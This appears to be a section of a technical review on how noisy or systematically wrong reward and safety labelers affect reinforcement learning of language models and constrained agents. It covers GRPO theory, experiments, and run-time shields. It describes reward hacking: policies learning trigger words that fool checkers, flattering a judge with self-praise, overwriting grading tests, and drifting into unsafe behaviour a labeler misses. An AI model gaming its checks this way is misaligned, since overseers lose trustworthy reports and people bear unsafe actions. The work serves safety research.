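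### J as a learning rate

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without any correction in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model attempts problems and a checker gives each answer a reward of one or zero. The paper analyses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this training. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the average then become more likely.

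Let p be the share of the model's answers to a prompt that are wrong. A right answer earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b, so the gap between them is 1 − a − b, which is J. Dividing by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, σ(p), turns the gap into J / σ(p). Rad and colleagues derive the speed at which p changes in the simplest case:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive as long as the model gives both right and wrong answers, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of change. Wrong answers disappear if J is positive, the model drifts if J is zero, and right answers disappear if J is negative. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

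They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect labels. The delay can be much longer late in training, when the share of wrong answers shrinks as 1 / t² with perfect labels but only as 1 / t with any false alarms, where t is training time. When nearly every answer is right, a perfect checker gives nearly identical rewards, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the few that differ. False alarms keep the standard deviation from shrinking, so training pushes less strongly against the remaining wrong answers.

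The result also assumes that training has no KL term. With one, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back toward the reference model, and that point depends on J. When the KL term is strong, the improvement over the reference model is roughly proportional to J / σ, so noisier labels mean a worse final model however long training lasts. Safe RLHF and many other methods of training language models have a KL term.

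### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the unit-test verdicts and ran each setting five times, without a KL term. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
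| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The signs matched the prediction, but the sizes fit less well, since a J of −0.1 should have produced a slow decline, not a collapse. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because a deteriorating model may write answers that exceed the token limit. The software gives those answers a reward of zero, which adds false alarms and lowers J further. The runs also stopped after 1,410 updates, too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

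The most striking result in favour of this view comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv et al., 2025). Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. At 50% flips, where J is zero, the model learned nothing.

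Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and measured the average share of unit tests passed. With some probability, they inverted every verdict in a prompt's group of answers. Runs without inverted verdicts averaged 0.890 late in training. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered this average by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by two. With three to six runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than these drops, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points or a gain of 1.8. The best score fell by 8 points when 40% of the groups were inverted and by 30 points at 50%.

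Inverting the verdicts on a whole group of answers is an unusually mild error. It reverses every comparison within the group, so with a flip probability q, the average update is exactly (1 − 2q) times the clean one, before clipping and excluding penalties for badly formatted answers. Flipping verdicts on individual answers, by contrast, scrambles the ranking within the group. At a flip rate of 10%, individual flips reduced Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while whole-group flips reduced it to 0.891. The figure for individual flips rests on only two runs, but it is probably more relevant to a safety labeler, which can misjudge one response and get the next one right.

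Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a prompt was repeated. A wrong verdict in one pass over the data could therefore be corrected in the next, whereas a real labeler would repeat the error. They state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. In a setup closer to real use, they replaced the unit tests with a language model judge, with one run per judge. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

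Other models tolerate much less label noise. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards. J was 0.4 in that case, so according to the analysis, learning should only have slowed. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That training had a fixed length, a KL term and no limit on the size of policy changes. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

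The successes may be partly due to the Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so none of that gain can come from information in the labels. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that training with noisy or random rewards, including the method of Lv and colleagues, failed to transfer from Qwen2.5 to the Llama and OLMo models. One proposed explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The cause is still in dispute, but a high MATH-500 score is weak evidence that a model learned from noisy labels.

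More computation doesn't necessarily make up for bad labels either. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with random errors in the verdicts, and increased the number of answers sampled per prompt. The models still did worse than those trained on clean verdicts, and each increase helped less than the last. This counts against the practical advice that people draw from "rate, not fate", though it doesn't quite refute the claim itself, which concerns longer training and not more answers per prompt.

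### Which error costs more

Two labelers with the same J can have very different mixtures of misses and false alarms. In the two runs by Rad and colleagues at J = 0.3, the model gained 1.8 points when all the errors were misses and 3.2 points when they were all false alarms. They conclude that misses are especially dangerous and say that their theoretical rates support this. But the late-training rates suggest the opposite, because false alarms slow the decline of wrong answers from 1 / t² to 1 / t.

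The factor J / σ(p) is a better explanation. For a prompt that the model answers correctly 12.8% of the time, its average before training, J / σ(p) is 1.56 with only false alarms and 0.68 with only misses. Learning therefore starts more than twice as fast with only false alarms. The two values are equal when the model answers correctly half the time, and above that the order reverses. At 90% correct, J / σ(p) is 0.68 with only false alarms and 1.76 with only misses.

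Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that false alarms reduced accuracy faster than misses, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found. The formula would predict this result for models that already solve more than half of their problems. An agent that behaves safely most of the time is in the same position, so if GRPO trained it on safety verdicts, false alarms would slow its learning more than misses would. This comparison covers only the speed of learning, not how much harm an unsafe action does.

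Plesner and colleagues tested 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their experiment could not have shown whether one error is worse than the other. Each group of answers had one chance of having all its passes turned into failures, and a separate chance of having all its failures turned into passes. If only one of these happened, every answer got the same reward and the model learned nothing from the group. If both happened, the ranking was inverted. Swapping the two rates leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged. Plesner and colleagues say that the experiment establishes no general preference, though Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to prioritise precision, which means avoiding misses.

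*TinyV* (2025) found that a rule-based mathematics checker wrongly rejected about 20% of the answers sampled in training. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the prompts, compared with 35% when a language model rechecked the answers. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, so these false alarms removed hard prompts on which the model was making progress. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting the false alarms raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5, so the errors did more than delay learning.

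Some other checkers err mostly through misses. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured a language model that checked answers to olympiad problems and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Its J can't have been above 0.13 and its approvals were nearly worthless, yet almost all the answers it rejected were wrong. A developer with a safety labeler like this could learn more from its flags than from its passes, but couldn't tell that from J alone.

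### Gradient corrections and where they fail

Applying the surrogate reward before GRPO's normalisation has no effect. The surrogate shifts every reward by the same amount and divides it by J, and GRPO then cancels both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi note that the newer methods avoid this by applying the correction after normalisation.

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes two such methods. The backward correction is the same as the surrogate reward and needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only the false-alarm rate, a. One version gives each accepted answer a weight of a and each rejected answer a weight of −(1 − a). Right answers then average (1 − a)a − a(1 − a) = 0, and wrong answers average −J, whatever the miss rate. The update therefore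 points in the right direction without division by J, which helps to explain why Cai and colleagues found the forward method more stable under heavy noise. They estimate the false-alarm rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers.

The benefit of correction depends on how well the errors match the theory's assumptions. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker's false alarms depended on the format of the answer. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the flip rates from a labelled sample and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics with learned reward models.

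Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on a different kind of error. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. They found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right in an earlier version of this dataset, which had seemed to show that models learn well from wrong keys. After they removed those answers, training entirely on wrong keys gave a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on clean data. With half the keys wrong, the forward correction did not consistently beat plain GRPO, even though they supplied it with the true noise rates.

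Calculating J separately for each question explains the failure. On a question with a correct key, J is 1. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so the false-alarm rate is 100% and J is zero or negative. Training on that question teaches the mistake. A correction based on the average rates treats both kinds of question alike, so it can't restore the right direction on the mislabelled ones. More training doesn't help, because the key is wrong every time.

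Errors made by people have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones, and the forward correction did not reliably close the gap. Safety labels could have the same problem if annotators misread the rule for one type of request and so mislabelled every response to it.

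### From correct answers to a safety budget

Most of these experiments reward correct answers and do not enforce a safety budget. When correctness is the only aim, the best policy for every positive J is to answer everything correctly. A constrained agent's best policy usually uses up its whole labelled budget, so random errors slow learning and also change the final policy, by the amounts worked out in the previous section. "Rate, not fate" therefore doesn't hold under a binding budget unless the developer corrects the costs or the budget.

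This view fits best when a guard classifier supplies the whole reward, as in the first Qwen3Guard run. If the guard's errors are random and there is no KL term, the analysis of Rad and colleagues applies with "safe" in place of "right". With a budget, only the direction of the signal carries over. As long as J is above zero, replacing a safe step with an unsafe one raises the expected labelled cost, so a higher multiplier still pushes the policy towards safety.

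Slower learning can also make training more dangerous. A robot that learns at half speed in a real building spends twice as long in the same unsafe stages and takes about twice as many unsafe actions, whereas a language model that learns mathematics at half speed wastes computing time.

The weakest assumption of the optimistic view is that one J describes all behaviour. Suppose a labeler has no false alarms and always catches nine kinds of unsafe action, but never catches a tenth. If all ten are equally common, its miss rate is 10% and its J is 0.9, which looks excellent. For the tenth kind alone, J is zero, so the cost signal never discourages it, and any reward it earns makes it more common. Egashira and colleagues studied errors of this sort by building checkers that accept any answer containing a certain keyword.

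## The view that training steers the policy into the labeler's misses

Training rewards the policy for doing the task and penalizes it only for actions the labeler marks as unsafe, so the policy benefits from taking a missed unsafe action whenever that action brings more reward than the safe alternative. On this pessimistic view, training makes the missed behaviour more common, so a miss rate measured before training is a poor guide to the trained policy.

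### A policy with three choices

Suppose an agent does one job per episode and can do it in three ways. An unsafe job has a true cost of one, and the budget is 0.05, so at most one job in twenty may be unsafe. The labeler has no false alarms.

| Behaviour | Reward | True cost | Labelled cost | Best share, correct labels | Best share, this labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and safe | 6 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
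| Fast, unsafe, flagged | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Fast, unsafe, missed | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 95% |

With correct labels, the best policy works slowly on 95% of jobs and uses its cost budget on the other 5%, where it chooses the behaviour that earns 10. Its average reward is 6.2. With this labeler, the best policy never works slowly, because the missed behaviour has the same labelled cost and earns 3 more. The average reward rises to 9.05. The labelled cost is 0.05, exactly on budget, but the true cost is 1.0 because the policy behaves unsafely on every job.

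A labeler could do very well in a test before training and still miss most unsafe jobs afterward. Suppose the untrained policy works safely half the time and the labeler misses only 1% of its unsafe jobs, so J is 0.99. After training, the miss rate is 95%, although the labeler hasn't changed. Correcting the budget for the rates measured before training would lower it only from 0.05 to 0.0495, and the policy would replace a few flagged jobs with missed ones. Even a budget of zero would leave the true cost at 1.0.

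The multiplier doesn't reveal the problem either. It settles at 1 with this labeler, compared with 4 with correct labels. A developer would see high reward, a met budget and a low multiplier, just as they would if safety were easy to achieve.

Rarity delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies a behaviour's share by exp(0.1 × net score) and then rescales the shares so that they sum to one. The missed behaviour starts at one hundredth of the safe one's share. The ratio of its share to the safe one's grows by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35, per round, so it catches up after about 15 rounds. If it were ten times rarer, it would need only about eight more. The model doesn't apply when a behaviour is so rare that no batch contains an example, because training then has no instance of it to reinforce.

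Partial detection can greatly reduce the true cost. Suppose the labeler catches the third behaviour at random with probability k. For any k between 0.05 and 0.75, that behaviour brings more reward per unit of labelled cost than the flagged one, so the policy uses its whole budget on it and the true cost is 0.05 / k. Catching half of these jobs lowers the true cost from 1.0 to 0.1, and catching a tenth lowers it to 0.5. If k is below 0.05, every job is still unsafe. The pessimistic argument is strongest for blind spots, where the labeler catches almost nothing.

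### Measuring the true cost is not enough

A developer might set the multiplier from the true cost, for example by having people inspect finished episodes, and use the labeler just to score individual actions. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) shows how this can fail. Its agents train mostly on episodes simulated by a learned model, which also predicts cost, while real episodes set the multiplier.

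In their counterexample, a safe action has a reward of 0, an unsafe one has a reward of 1, and the cost budget is zero. The learned model has had no examples of the unsafe event and predicts zero cost for both actions. The violation does show up in real episodes, so the multiplier rises every round. But the predicted cost it multiplies is zero, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action however high the multiplier goes. With the three behaviours, the same arrangement would eliminate the flagged jobs and leave only missed ones.

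The result changes if the labeler catches even a tenth of the missed jobs and the true cost drives the multiplier. The multiplier then climbs to 30, which makes the average penalty on a missed job 3. That cancels the job's advantage over safe work, and the true cost settles at 0.05. An accurate total cost can therefore make up for a labeler that rarely catches these jobs, but not for one that never does.

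Training can also produce underestimates of cost even when every label is right. The cost critic, the network that predicts future cost, makes noisy predictions. When the policy is over budget, updates favour the actions with the lowest predictions, and the lowest of several noisy predictions tends to be too low. If two actions each have a true cost of 1, and each prediction is independently 0.5 too high or too low with equal chance, the lower prediction averages 0.75.

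In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that the critics in two standard constrained algorithms consistently predicted lower costs than the average measured over 1,000 episodes. Their method stores states that have already produced a cost and adds an extra cost near them. It reduced violations in their experiments, where the environment supplied the true cost. With a learned labeler, the method would never store a state whose cost the labeler misses.

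### The theory of corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the general problem a formal model. A corrupt reward Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, plus a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1 for each state. It also has a corruption function C, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

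R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The agent receives only the observed reward R̂, but its performance depends on the true reward Ṙ. Regret is the gap between the total true reward the agent collects and the total the best policy would collect if it knew both functions. In one example, a household robot gets the highest possible reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water shorts out the sensor.

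The model covers a constrained agent with a fixed multiplier λ. The agent's observed reward is r − λĉ and its true reward is r − λc, after rescaling to between 0 and 1. A miss is then a corruption that makes the observed reward too high by λ.

Their impossibility theorem states that if the true reward and the corruption can be any functions, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world whose true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and whose corruption function undoes the reversal. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to one per step, so it can't do better in one without doing worse in the other.

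This assumes that observed reward has no connection to true reward, which makes the signal far worse than a real labeler's. Everitt and colleagues therefore made the problem easier by assuming that at most q states are corrupt, that some states may be known to be safe from corruption, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still fail almost completely. They construct a set of worlds, each with at most two corrupt states, in which its average regret approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. When n is 100, this limit is 0.99.

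An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does equally badly in the worst case. It still prefers some observed value, and the state with that value may be the corrupt one. The problem arises because an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it never gets evidence that a reading is too high.

One solution is to let the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a supervisor in the laboratory about the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward, and that its average regret falls to zero over time, if it receives a report on every state from either a state known to be safe or more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the majority is right. The proof assumes that a report's accuracy depends on where the agent is when it receives the report.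 A labeler with fixed weights repeats its mistakes wherever the agent asks, so the agent needs an independent source of judgement.

Another remedy is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold instead of choosing the state with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the environment meets the other assumptions, the average regret is at most about 0.06. In a test on a 25-tile grid with four good tiles and one corrupt tile, standard Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.009. The best quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.77, though results varied widely between runs. With only one good tile, the best average true reward was 0.38. The method needs good options to greatly outnumber corrupt ones, which a developer can't easily check without knowing where the labeler's misses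 are.

### Overoptimising a learned reward

The best-known evidence that training exploits a learned model's errors comes from reward models. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised a language model against a smaller model, the gold score first rose and then fell. The fitted curve is

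R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (The β here is not the KL coefficient.) *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the log of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. When data is the limit, a tenfold increase from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 11%. These experiments measure the combined effect of all of a reward model's errors, so they can't show which errors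 caused the harm.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Robotics researchers noticed early that wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a simulated arm to reach a target and flipped some of its rewards. The arm still learned when many of its earned rewards were withheld, but it learned much less well when it was rewarded for failures. They explained that a false reward leads the agent to return to the same wrong place. Their flips were random, though, so no place was wrongly rewarded every time. The asymmetry could also arise because failures greatly outnumber successes early in training, so even a small error rate on failures produces more false rewards than real ones.

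Egashira and colleagues tested persistent errors directly. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add a precise error to the checker and still track true accuracy. Each run used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new problems per step. The table gives accuracy on 500 fresh problems after training. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

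| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
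| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run's but ends close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises, then levels off well below the clean run's. In a collapse, accuracy falls, in these experiments to almost zero. The same patterns appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

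Systematic false alarms only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The false-alarm rate started near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. A safety labeler with this kind of false alarm would lead a policy to adopt odd but safe habits, as long as some safe behaviour still passes.

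When the checker systematically accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly all the wrong answers passed by about step 50. Every answer to a problem then earned the same reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from. Egashira and colleagues next halved the accepted range, so that wrong answers passed only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The checker's miss rate was lower at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Training with a one-sided range probably leads the model to overestimate or underestimate.

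### What makes a miss exploitable

"Certainly" and "python" made wrong answers pass equally reliably, but training reinforced a whole way of answering that happened to contain the trigger, not just the word itself. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote something like a program and made up its output. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

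Egashira and colleagues capture the difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A\*(y) over all answers y that contain t

A\*(y) is the reward a perfect checker would give answer y, normalised within the answer's group as in GRPO. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same problems, and negative if they are right less often. The initial trigger frequency, which is the share of the untrained model's answers that contain the trigger, also matters.

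To test both, they took about 60 three-word phrases that the untrained OLMo model used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained a separate model for each phrase, with a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
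| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were less common, because they spread along with the correct reasoning that contained them. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common, but rarer ones faded before training could amplify them. The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but their runs ended at 2% and 89%. Each phrase had only one run, and 18 runs stopped early, so the boundary between the two outcomes is uncertain.

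How consistently the checker makes a mistake also matters. When it accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models never exploited the trigger, and training was almost as good as with a perfect checker. An explanation based on average reward fits all three results. When the checker accepts half of the wrong answers that contain the trigger, those answers earn 0.5 on average, so a model that is right more than half the time does better without the trigger. At 80%, the model needs to be right more than 80% of the time, which clean training achieves. At 100%, no model can do better without the trigger, however accurate it is. This explanation is simpler than Gupta and Joshi's, which attributes the 50% result to a low conditional advantage. That quantity is defined by a perfect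 checker, so it starts out the same at 50% as at 100%.

A constrained agent may not have this protection. In the arithmetic task, a right answer already earns the maximum, so a missed wrong answer never earns more. In the three-behaviour example, a missed unsafe job earns 9 and a safe one 6, so the unsafe job still earns more after the agent learns to do safe work reliably. The agent could therefore exploit a rare miss more and more often, in a situation where the arithmetic triggers faded. Training with lie detectors is a closer parallel to this case, because an undetected lie can earn more than the truth. The arithmetic results are the better guide for tasks where unsafe behaviour brings no extra reward.

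### Alternating with a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays. At that rate, the collapse caused by "python" still happened, but slightly later. Preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step.

In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger, and the faulty checker ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. But the models had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then gave every answer the same reward, so all further learning came from the steps with the perfect checker. A developer who tracked only the faulty checker's miss rate would have concluded that the remedy had failed.

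For a constrained agent, steps with the faulty labeler would not become neutral in this way, because missed unsafe work still earns more than safe work. In the three-behaviour example, correctly labeling a tenth of the jobs has the same average effect as using a labeler that catches a tenth of the missed kind of unsafe work. The true cost falls from 1.0 to 0.5 if the mixed labels also set the multiplier, and to the intended 0.05 if only the correct labels set it.

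### How far the finding extends

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their October 2026 review that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They call a miss, or wrong acceptance, exploitable when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce doing so. Across the 58 studies, exploitable misses led to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at first, while random errors mostly slowed learning. Systematic errors that the policy couldn't trigger either reduced accuracy gradually or had a limited effect.

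This explains why studies with similar error rates reach opposite conclusions, but it is harder to use for prediction, because researchers usually discover that a real checker's miss is exploitable when a policy exploits it. Gupta and Joshi say that there is still no theory of such errors and that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model and most used mathematics. Several central results rest on a single seed. Egashira and colleagues' experiments use one kind of arithmetic and errors that they designed.

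Some evidence comes from other tasks. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with a larger language model as the judge. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature: particular words, a layout, a tone or self-praise. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task, starting between training steps 68 and 478. Training without a bonus raised the score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

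The model began exploiting a feature sooner if the feature already tended to accompany good responses. On instruction following, it started using particular words to exploit the judge at step 116 and self-praise, which was more common in poor responses, at step 478. This fits the arithmetic results, in which triggers associated with right answers spread even when they started out less frequent. A slow start is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the judge's bias towards self-praise would have looked harmless if the run had ended at step 400.

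### Misses that stay harmless

The model never exploited the other two features, a tone in instruction-following responses and a layout in answers to health questions. The researchers suspect these were too rare for it to discover in the time available. In the arithmetic task, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so a checker that accepted every answer containing the word had no effect on it. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which models could overwrite the tests that graded them, but only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. A policy can't exploit a labeler's miss if it never produces the outputs that the labeler misjudges, although a more capable policy, or one that explores more, might find them.

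The most careful counterevidence comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which studies errors that nobody designed. Small models learned to write short Python programs, graded either by the original tests, about three per task, or by a set of about 105 extra tests. The original tests accept some wrong programs every time, so these misses are systematic. After 400 training steps with five seeds, the main model's accuracy on new tasks was 0.20 points lower with the original tests, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The rate of wrongly accepted programs was as high in the first few steps as later, and it didn't grow when training ran twice as long.

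Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on the same tasks. One likely reason is that each miss was specific to one task. A wrong program that passes one task's tests does not help on the next, so training had no general habit, such as writing "python", to reinforce. Wrong programs also received no more reward than correct ones. A safety labeler might do as little damage if its misses are scattered and bring no extra reward, but it would do more if it overlooked a whole category of unsafe behavior that does.

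Accuracy on new tasks is also a lenient measure of safety. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and an audit of all 2,821 wrongly accepted programs in the main experiment found that about 48% contained real bugs, while the rest failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as faults in the tests themselves. These errors hardly matter when training a coding model if it learns just as well, but for a constrained agent, each unsafe action the labeler misses is a harm in itself, whether or not the behavior carries over to new tasks.

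## The view that a run-time filter with a known miss rate bounds the harm

Because a shield acts at run time, it can stop a hazard no matter how the policy came to propose it. Suppose a shield misses 2% of hazards and replaces every action it blocks with a safe one. In a 100-step episode, the agent can propose at most 100 hazards, so on average at most two get through. That is within a budget of 5, even if training went badly. On this view, developers don't have to predict what training will do to the policy, as long as they know the shield's miss rate.

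### A shield that knows the true state

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction, both written by a programmer. The specification states what must never happen. The abstraction is a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. It can leave out most details, but it must allow for everything the environment might do that affects safety.

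One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between one and two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks the worst possible flows and the controller sets the valve. It finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in this region. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and the level must stay below 100.

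The guarantee follows by induction. The agent starts in the winning region, every state there has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action keeps the agent in the region. The agent therefore never reaches an unsafe state, even if it has learned nothing yet.

This proof assumes that the shield reads the state correctly. In a test on the Atari game Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield got the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real robot has no such source and often has to estimate its state with a learned model.

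Suppose a learned gauge reads 93 litres when the tank holds 96. The shield lets the valve open, which would be safe at 93, but three seconds later the tank could hold 102. A correct reading one second later comes too late, because closing the valve early would break the three-second rule. The solution of the game is still correct, but the proof fails because an action that is safe in the estimated state may be unsafe in the true one. After one such error, the agent may be outside the winning region, where the shield may have no safe action available.

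Some learned shields classify each pair of state and action directly, without solving a safety game. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that blocking actions this way assumes the shield is accurate, because an error can rule out the best safe action. Such a shield also has no winning region to rely on, so its miss rate limits how safe it can be.

### Setting the miss rate with held-out hazards

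Conformal calibration can give a learned model a chosen miss rate, even when the model is poor. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. The system predicts the distance to the nearest car and warns the driver if the prediction falls below a threshold. The developers would use conformal calibration to set this threshold for the miss rate they chose.

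1. Collect n hazards that played no part in training the model. These are situations in which another car really did come too close.
2. Record the distance that the model predicted in each one.
3. Sort the predictions from largest to smallest, and set the threshold at the k-th largest.
4. In use, give a warning whenever the predicted distance is at or below the threshold.

The system misses a new hazard only if the hazard's predicted distance is among the k largest of all n + 1. If the new hazard is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance of a miss is at most k / (n + 1). This bound is 2% with 49 hazards and k = 1, and also with 999 hazards and k = 20.

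The ranking requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration hazards and the new one must be equally likely. This is weaker than independence. Luo and colleagues give the example of several moments from one car journey, which resemble each other but can each still be exchangeable with a calibration set drawn from many other journeys.

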